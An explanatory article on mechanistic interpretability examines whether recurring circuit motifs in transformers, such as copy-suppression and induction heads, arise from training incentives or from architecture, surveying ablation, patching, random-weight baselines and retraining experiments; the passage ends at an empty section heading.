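# Whether circuit motifs in transformers come from training incentives or from the architecture

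## What the question asks, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Nobody assigns jobs to the parts, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, keep finding components whose jobs a person can recognise. Many of these are attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some kinds of head appear in many models, regardless of who trained them. A kind of component or circuit that recurs in this way is called a motif, and it is much less clear why motifs form than what they do.

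GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains a good example. Given "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. A head near the end of the network, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed that this is the head's main role across ordinary web text and that the head reduces the model's overall error. They also wrote that they do not know why language models form such heads. The arrangement is odd because training could presumably have made the earlier layers raise the score of "love" less, instead of producing a later head that lowers it.

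### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

For each token position, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result, so the vector at any depth is a running sum. For example, if the embedding is (1, 0), one attention head adds (0, 2) and a later head adds (−1, 0), the sum is (0, 2). The later head has cancelled the embedding's contribution. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some real heads clear information in this way, so a head with a mostly negative output may be freeing space and have little to do with predicting the next word.

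Each layer has a set of attention heads, twelve in each of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, followed by a feed-forward network (or MLP) that works on each position separately. A head has two separable parts. The query-key part decides which tokens to read, and the output-value part decides what to write from them. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head at position i computes:

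- a score for each position j up to and including i: sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d
- an attention weight, by the softmax function: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
- an output to add to the residual stream: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, d is the length of the head's query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 Small), and training sets the matrices W_QK and W_OV. Suppose a head at the final "and" gives scores of 0, 2 and 1 to the tokens "in", "love" and "and". Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

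The weights always sum to one, because softmax divides by the total. If all three scores had been 0, or all three −10, each token would have received a weight of one third. A head therefore cannot give every token zero weight. This constraint matters for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in the text) that receive heavy attention regardless of their content.

At the last position, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a separate share for every head and every MLP. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates this a little. Suppose the earlier parts of the model give "love" a logit of 3 and "war" a logit of 2. If we ignore all other words, "war" has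 a probability of 0.27. Suppose also that the head above would subtract 3 from the logit for "love" if it gave that token all its attention, and that it writes nothing from the other two tokens. With an attention weight of 0.67, it subtracts 2. The logit for "love" drops to 1, and the probability of "war" rises to 0.73. The logit difference, "war" minus "love", has gone from −1 to +1.

Language models are trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If "war" came next, the loss on this token is 1.31 without the head and 0.31 with it. If the writer had repeated "love" instead, the figures would swap, and the head would raise the loss. How much such a head helps therefore depends on how often the training text repeats a word where the earlier layers predict a repeat.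 Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, computes how the loss on a small batch of text changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

Researchers usually learn what a component does in a finished model by disturbing it, for example through ablation, which removes the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which in the toy case returns the loss to 1.31. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. If the head subtracts 0.5 from "love" on average, mean ablation keeps that subtraction in place and the loss is 0.97. The head therefore appears to reduce the loss by 1.00 under zero ablation but by 0.66 under mean ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled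 because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, and writes that state into a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is +4 in the ordinary Colosseum run and −4 in the Louvre run, and that overwriting one layer's output in the Colosseum run brings it to −2. The patch has moved the logit difference three-quarters of the way to its Louvre value. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the experiment detects states that carry the landmark's identity and does not detect anything the prompts share. Its results also don't support claims about other kinds of prompts.

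### Six answers that "learned or architectural" runs together

People often ask whether a head like L10H7 is learned or architectural, but those two options cover at least six different answers.

Calling a head "learned" usually means that it forms because it lowers the loss on the training data, which is an incentive explanation. But training also produces things that do not lower the loss, and its results can depend on the training recipe, which includes learning rate, weight decay, dropout and batch size, even when data, loss and architecture are held fixed. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, can be written as an extra term in the loss, but it belongs with the recipe because it does not depend on the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites experiments on synthetic data in which the ability to learn from examples in the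 prompt appeared and then faded while the training loss was still falling. Regularisation, which includes weight decay, affected how long the ability lasted.

"Architectural" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a property is built in, so that it is present before training or holds whatever values the parameters take, as with attention weights that sum to one. It can also mean that the architecture forces a structure to develop, because any trained model of that design needs it to solve a given task. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which after seeing A B ... A attend to B and predict it again, develop only in models with at least two attention layers. This shows that an architecture can prevent a motif from forming. To show that the architecture forces induction heads to form, a researcher would also have to show that two-layer models have no other way of doing the task.

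A structure can also be a by-product of training that forms without itself lowering the loss. The standard example comes from image classifiers, many of which develop neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. The classifiers don't seem to need these neurons. Naomi Saphra, a researcher on training dynamics, told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that performance improves when experimenters prevent them from developing.

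Sometimes the motif is an artefact of measurement. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the patching method can change the conclusions about the same model. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped the heads of one model by how their activity rose and fell together. Switching off one of the groups lowered the model's loss, even though the grouping had looked like good evidence of a circuit, at about three standard deviations above a control that split the examples at random.

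The six explanations make different predictions, though they overlap more than is ideal. "Seeds" in the table are training runs that differ only in their random starting weights, data order or both. "Checkpoints" are copies of the weights saved during a run.

| Explanation | At random initialisation | Across checkpoints | Across seeds | When data, loss or architecture changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
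| Incentive from data and loss | Absent | Appears when it starts to lower the loss; may fade if something better replaces it | The same function recurs, usually in different heads | Weakens or disappears once data or loss stop rewarding it |
| Built in | Present | Present throughout, though training may change its strength | Present in all | Indifferent to data and loss; goes when the relevant part of the design goes |
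| Forced by the architecture | Absent | Appears by the time the model can do the task | Present in every run that solves the task | Survives any data or loss that still demand the task; another design can do without it |
| Training recipe | Usually absent | Timing and persistence follow the settings | Recurs while the recipe stays the same | Can disappear under a new recipe with all three held fixed |
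| By-product | Absent | Appears alongside some other change; may outlast it | Recurs only if the process behind it does | Follows that process; blocking the structure alone leaves the loss no worse |
| Artefact of measurement | May show up even here | Comes and goes with the metric | May recur, because the same method meets every run | Follows changes of method more than changes to the model |

Researchers most often cite recurrence across seeds as evidence that a motif is important, but recurrence does little to distinguish the six explanations in the table, because all of them are consistent with it. Studying an untrained model helps more, but mainly in identifying what is built in. None of the six explanations predicts that layer 10, head 7 in particular will suppress copying. The heads in a layer have equivalent places in the architecture and, as Barez and colleagues note, are interchangeable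 at the start of training, so an explanation has to be about a kind of head and perhaps its rough depth.

The most informative experiments retrain the model with one ingredient changed. Their results can still mislead, since a change to the data may alter both which behaviors lower the loss and which tasks the model has to solve. Training incentives and architecture can also both be causes of the same motif. For example, an induction head may require two attention layers and help only when the training text is repetitive. In that case, researchers can still ask which changes would make the head disappear, but there is no good answer to whether data or architecture is the "real" cause.

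### Why present function may not be the reason a head formed

Ablating L10H7 shows that the head lowers GPT-2 Small's loss now, but not why the head developed. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, Saphra warns against inferring origin from present use, and compares explanations that look only at the finished model to folk tales about how the leopard got its spots. Evolutionary biology offers other explanations for a trait. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost its earlier use. It may have been a stepping stone to something else, as light sensing was to the eye, or a side effect that never had a use. Any of these is plausible in a language model because early training differs enough from late training. The model at first behaves much like a table of short word sequences and picks up longer-range structure later.

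An attention head's function can change during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. In the finished models the two sets barely overlap, and removing function-vector heads damages the model's ability to pick up a task from examples far more than removing induction heads does. But many function-vector heads began as induction heads, with induction scores that rose early in training and fell as the newer function developed. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. Someone who studied only the finished model would explain these heads by their present function and miss the one they had when they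 first formed. Yin and Steinhardt say it is speculation whether the earlier function helped the later one to form.

Ablation can overstate a component's importance, because the rest of the network has adapted to the component's presence. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a neuron whose removal wrecks a model's French may simply interact strongly with everything else. Ablation can also understate importance, because some models contain backup heads that take over when an earlier head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a head that added 2 to a logit would seem to add only 0.6. The size of an effect in the finished model is therefore weak evidence about whether that effect is why the head formed.

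Tracking an attention head through training helps explain why it formed, since a head is unlikely to have formed because of a benefit that appeared only much later. But a head and a benefit that appear together may share a cause, so tracking alone can't show that one led to the other. Saphra states in an essay that causal claims need interventions. In one such experiment, which Barez and colleagues call the forked run, researchers continue training from a single checkpoint several times, change one factor between the runs, and compare the resulting models.

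### Models with public training histories

All this requires models whose developers have published more than the final weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit studies look at one model and often at one checkpoint, so that when somebody finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small it is usually unknown whether GPT-2 Medium, or another seed, has it too. Four public suites make the comparison possible:

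- Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a family of models in many sizes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives the count as 154 checkpoints per size, from random initialisation to 300 billion tokens of training.
- OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data and code as well as intermediate checkpoints.
- OLMoE is the same institute's mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the 64 small feed-forward networks in every layer. About 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.
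- The Stanford CRFM GPT-2 models are retrainings of GPT-2 Small and Medium from several seeds by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The project's name was Mistral, and it has no connection with the French company behind Mistral 7B.

OpenAI published only the final weights of the original GPT-2 Small, so nobody outside the company can observe how L10H7 formed during training. Researchers' knowledge of how such heads form comes from similar heads in other models.

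## What untrained and hand-built transformers already do

To decide whether a motif comes from the architecture, researchers need to know what a transformer with random weights does and how it scores on the tools they use to study trained transformers. Building parts of a transformer by hand also helps, because it shows what the architecture can do and which learned parts it doesn't need.

### Random layers with trained embeddings

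Transformers learn some algorithmic tasks easily. This may be because the architecture helps gradient descent find the right weights, or because a random transformer already contains the computation and needs only suitable inputs. To distinguish these explanations, Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze every attention head and MLP at its random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (vectors that encode each token's position) and the unembedding matrix. Their main models had two layers, a residual stream of width 1,024 and about 25 million frozen parameters. On the task with the smallest vocabulary, they trained only about 90,000 parameters.

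The first of the four tasks, modular addition, is to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 199. In the second, needle-in-a-haystack, the model sees up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to give the value paired with it. The third is to add ten-digit numbers, and the fourth is to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random initializations.

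| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The haystack task matters most here because fully trained models often solve it with induction heads. Zhong and Andreas found a similar attention pattern in a random transformer. Given the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final b to the 2. Neither head's query-key matrix was trained, but attention scores also depend on the embeddings, and training can find embeddings that produce high scores for the right pairs. A width of 16 offers far fewer directions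 to choose from than a width of 1,024, which fits the collapse in the table's second column.

The computation for induction heads was available at initialisation, but the heads are not built in, because training brought the computation out. With random embeddings the model cannot do the task, and training the unembedding alone brought accuracy to only 17.7 per cent. The pattern appeared after gradient descent had used the loss to choose the embeddings.

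Random layers also do much worse than trained ones on other tasks. When Zhong and Andreas tested models of width 128 on memorising 262,144 arbitrary associations, the fully trained model learned 80.5 per cent and the random one 4.5 per cent. On a dataset of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Zhong and Andreas conclude that random layers can perform only computations that fit into a small number of dimensions. They leave open whether ordinary training develops the computations available at the start or finds different ones, so their results do not show where the induction heads of a fully trained model come from.

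### Interpretability scores on random weights

A random transformer can also falsely appear to have learned something. The sparse autoencoder, a popular interpretability tool, is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for a concept. There are too many latents to read by hand, so a language model usually writes an explanation of what activates each one. A test then measures whether a language model can use that explanation to tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones.

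Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model's own weights at step 0, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
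- the same replacement, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random embedding for each occurrence of each token, so that even repeated tokens had different embeddings. They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 latents from each.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from random models better at the smallest model sizes. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

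Random models may score so well because their latents can respond to single words. In the step-0 model, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to explain, and a random network can produce them because a given token always enters with the same embedding and random layers preserve much of the token's identity. The control removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens, and found that the spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Trained models therefore do contain more complex features, but the standard score does not detect the difference.

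Measurements of attention heads can go wrong in a similar way. In a GPT-style model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If an untrained head spreads its attention evenly over those positions, the first token receives a weight of 1 from the first position, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third and so on. In a ten-token text, the first token receives an average of 0.29 over all ten positions, and the tenth receives 0.01. Ranking tokens by average attention received would therefore put the first token at the top even though the model has learned nothing.

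### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem and propose a test based on random networks. The researcher first applies a method to the trained network and records a score, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The next step is to randomise the network B times, keeping its architecture, and to run the whole method again on each copy. The p-value is then:

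p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match or beat the trained one, so the test need not take much compute.

Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. The probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers outperformed those on the randomised copies. The other layers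 may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is available from the identity of the words and survives a pass through random layers.

The choice of random network determines what the test measures. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, keeping the trained embeddings but randomising the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison isolates what the trained layers add to the embeddings, whereas randomising everything would measure the effect of training as a whole. To measure the effect of later training, a partly trained checkpoint can serve as the baseline. Step 0, the obvious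 baseline for a training study, may be too easy to beat. In the autoencoder experiments of Heap and colleagues, random weights scaled to match the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 weights did.

A score that is as high on random weights as on trained ones reflects the architecture, the input or the metric, and is no evidence that training produced a motif. Head counts from the start of a run, such as those for Pythia at step 1, may reflect these factors too. A motif that is absent at step 0 is not built in, but it did not necessarily form because it lowers the loss.

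Beating random networks also doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. Méloux and colleagues describe a system with two parts, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. To see that both parts contribute, a researcher has to intervene on each one separately, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The system's output then becomes 1, whereas the circuit containing only B would still output 0.

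### Transformers compiled from written programs

In some transformers, the motifs are hard-coded. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights without data or training. It implements steps that move information between positions as attention heads and steps that work on a single position as MLPs.

One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position and produces 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another program sorts a list of distinct numbers. Its first attention layer helps count how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. Its second attention layer then moves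 the numbers to their places.

Hand-built models prove that a transformer can carry out a given algorithm, but not that training would find the same weights. Lindner and colleagues took compiled models and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all other weights and used a loss that penalised any departure from each layer's original output. The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. The sorting model also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original sorting model had used a separate dimension for each possible position in the list, while the compressed one seemed to represent the position as a single number. Gradient descent found another way to do the task even with most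 of the design fixed, which is a reason to be careful about claims that an architecture forces one particular mechanism.

The compiler also requires a special token at the start of every sequence, which heads attend to when they have nothing else to select. This resembles the attention sinks of trained language models, although here the token is there by design. Compiled models are far simpler than language models and omit layer normalisation, so they can show that a sink would be useful but not why trained models develop one.

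### Translation models with fixed attention patterns

Other researchers have hard-coded only the attention patterns in translation models and trained the rest as usual. These models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Self-attention moves information within each half, and cross-attention moves it from the encoder to the decoder. In trained translation models, many self-attention heads just attend to a neighbouring word, which raises the question of whether the model needs to learn these patterns.

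Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three heads attended to the current, previous and next token, and the other four covered wider stretches of the sentence. The heads could still learn what information to pass on, but not which positions to read it from. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. With 2.9 million training sentences, fixing the seven heads lowered the score from 25.0 to 24.6 for English-to-German and from 31.0 to 30.6 for German-to-English. Fixing the eighth head made almost no further difference. With only 133,000 training sentences, the Vietnamese-to-English score rose from 26.2 to 29.2, presumably because the model no longer had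 to learn useful attention patterns from so little text.

The one learned head still helped the model choose between meanings of a word. Switching it off in the German-to-English model lowered accuracy on one test of this ability from 83.4 to 81.6 per cent, and from 79.3 to 76.1 per cent when the decoder had one layer instead of six.

In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) also fixed the decoder's self-attention and, in some models, its cross-attention. Each fixed self-attention head weighted tokens by a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. The table shows BLEU scores for five of their eight comparisons.

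| Languages and dataset | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head, rest fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (small) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English to Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English to German (large) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

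Replacing learned self-attention patterns with fixed ones lowered translation quality only slightly, but fixing the cross-attention patterns as well lowered it a lot. A single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer recovered much of that loss. The model still needed self-attention to move information between words. When You and colleagues removed it entirely from the English-to-Romanian model, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0.

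The rest of the network partly made up for the fixed attention patterns. In a four-layer model, removing the MLPs lowered BLEU by 1.8 with learned self-attention and by 3.2 with fixed self-attention. Fixed self-attention still lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 87.5 to 85.8 per cent, and the gap was wider when the subject and verb were further apart.

These experiments show that translation models don't need learned self-attention patterns to translate well, so the architecture does not force such patterns to develop. Ordinary models plausibly learn to attend to neighbouring words because doing so is useful. When Raganato and colleagues switched off the fixed previous-word head in their trained German and English models, translation quality fell by about 3 BLEU, more than for any other head. But those models had trained with the head fixed in place, so the drop measures its value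 only in a network that had adapted to it.

The results may not carry over to GPT-style language models. A head with a fixed pattern attends to the same relative positions whatever the words are, so it cannot search for an earlier occurrence of the current word. A translation model can use cross attention to look things up by content, but GPT-style models have no cross attention, so any such search has to happen in self-attention, where induction heads form.

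## Induction heads and the training data that produce them

GPT-style models look up earlier text through self-attention, and induction heads are the best-understood attention heads that do this. They are a good first case for separating the effects of training incentives from those of architecture, because researchers have changed the architecture, the loss and the training text and checked whether induction heads still form.

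### How two heads continue a repeated pair

Take the sequence A B C A. To predict B after the second A, an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides the work into four steps:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the token just before it, using position alone.
2. This head writes the content of A into the vector at B, in directions that B's own content does not occupy. The vector at B now means, roughly, "this is B, and it follows A".
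3. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A compares A with what the previous-token head wrote at each position, and finds a match at B.
4. The induction head copies the content of B to the position of the second A, where it raises the logit for B.

If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, B receives an attention weight of 0.98.

An induction head's weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identify induction heads with a string of random tokens that appears twice. From each token in the second copy, an induction head must attend to the token that followed it in the first copy and raise that token's logit. The head's average attention weight on these tokens is called its prefix-matching score, and several later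 studies use it to track induction heads through training.

### Why standard attention needs two layers

In the first layer, the attention score between the second A and an earlier position depends only on the two tokens' embeddings and positions. B's embedding contains no information about A coming before it. A first-layer head can match the second A to the earlier A, but it would then copy A instead of B. One layer has to move information about A to B's position before a later layer can search for it there.

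A one-layer transformer can do the induction heads task if it is large enough. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that for one layer, the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

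The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She has to send at least k bits to be sure that he gets it. Her bits are placed in a sequence, and Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another "?", so a model that performs induction outputs the bit he wants. But in a one-layer model each head only computes a weighted average over the tokens, so Alice can add up the contribution of her own tokens and send Bob the totals. He adds the contribution of his markers and reads off the answer. The totals take up roughly heads × dimension × precision bits, so that product can't be much smaller than k.

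Two layers are also enough for harder versions of the task. A first-order induction head matches one earlier token, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. Like hand-built models, these proofs do not show whether training finds such weights.

### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, which covers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's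 training.

The change was big enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve, a stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that the bump did not coincide with a scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay. Some small models they trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

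Induction heads also make some predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The heads lower the average loss only if the training text repeats its word pairs often enough to outweigh such mistakes.

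Olsson and colleagues took the timing as evidence that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They called the evidence for large models correlational. Some other skill, such as combining the outputs of heads in different layers, might have appeared at the same time and made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In attention, each position offers a key, and a head compares its query with these keys to decide where to attend. The smeared-key model mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it:

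new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets a separate α for each head, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works as usual. If it is close to 0, each token's key is nearly the key of the token before it. In the sequence A B C A, a single head at the final A can then search for A, attend to B, and copy B without a previous-token head. The head copies B rather than A because the formula shifts the keys but not the content that the head copies.

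With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models had fallen short because their keys carried no information about the previous token, not because shallow networks are generally weak. In-context learning already lowered the loss on the training text, and a small architectural change let gradient descent find it. The change also altered the circuit while keeping its function, since one head now did what had previously taken two.

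Smearing made induction heads easier to build, but the ordinary and smeared models both trained on text full of repetition. Because the comparison holds the incentive fixed, it doesn't show that the architecture makes induction heads form. The experiment also doesn't show that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues describe them as the minimal mechanism for the improvement and accept that large models may have others.

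### Removing the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the architecture and changing the loss. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, and left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the text. They stayed in the model's input, but predicting them did not lower the loss. As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of tokens left out of the loss at random.

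After 5,000 steps, they tested how often each model could continue a repeated string of random tokens:

| Training loss | Accuracy on repeated random tokens |
|---|---|
| All tokens count | 93.7% |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% |
| Repeated pairs left out | 13.3% |

The model without the reward for copying developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its in-context learning did not change abruptly. The architecture and text were the same in every condition, so this is strong evidence for an incentive explanation, although the main results come from one seed each.

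However, the new loss also penalises induction heads, in addition to removing the reward for them. After a repeated A, it counts only the predictions where A has a new successor, so copying the old successor is always a mistake. The loss would therefore favour anti-induction heads, which lower the old successor's score. A loss that was neutral towards copying might leave more induction heads in place.

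The model still learned some copying. By the end of training, its accuracy on the random strings was 66 per cent below the ordinary model's. One reason may be that copying still helped the model predict near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a leading space. When Şahin and colleagues also left out pairs of similar tokens, which raised the excluded share to 52.5 per cent, the gap grew to 89 per cent.

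These models also provided a test of Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the model with little copying scored 19.5 per cent on average and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the model with little copying did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1. Models can evidently learn such tasks without suddenly forming strong induction heads, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for these tasks.

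### Controlled experiments on small tasks

Earlier researchers had changed the data directly, in tasks much simpler than language. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by one for the model to label. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or read them from the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the final character's class had already appeared three times.

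Transformers learned to read labels from the sequence when the training data were bursty and contained many rare classes, and they did this better with 1,600 classes than with 100. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not acquire the ability, and neither did transformers trained on data without these properties, so it depended on both the architecture and the data.

Reddy reproduced these effects in a network with only two attention layers of one head each, and found that the ability appeared when an induction head abruptly formed. When every sequence contained a labelled example of the right class, either memorising or copying could bring the loss to zero. Reddy proposes that the outcome depends on which solution the network learns faster. More classes slow memorising, while more examples in the sequence speed up copying. An incentive to reduce the loss can therefore leave open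 which mechanism the network learns.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the heads form so suddenly. They used a similar task with random labels and a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote some of the network's activations with the values a finished component would supply, and let gradient descent learn the rest. In ordinary training, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped steeply. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed this little. Supplying everything the first layer would compute shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000.

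The circuit has three parts: the first-layer head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. The loss curve became smooth only when two of these were in place from the start. Each part is easy to learn when the others work but helps little without them, which would explain the plateau in the loss. The data affected the parts separately. More character classes delayed the matching, and more possible labels delayed the copying.

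Singh and colleagues also found more induction heads than the task needed. The strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other heads together did the same without it. A network trained with only one active head in its second layer still solved the task, but took longer to learn it. The network forms an induction head because doing so lowers the loss, while the surplus heads seem to arise because several heads learn at once, which speeds up training.

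### Predicting when the heads form

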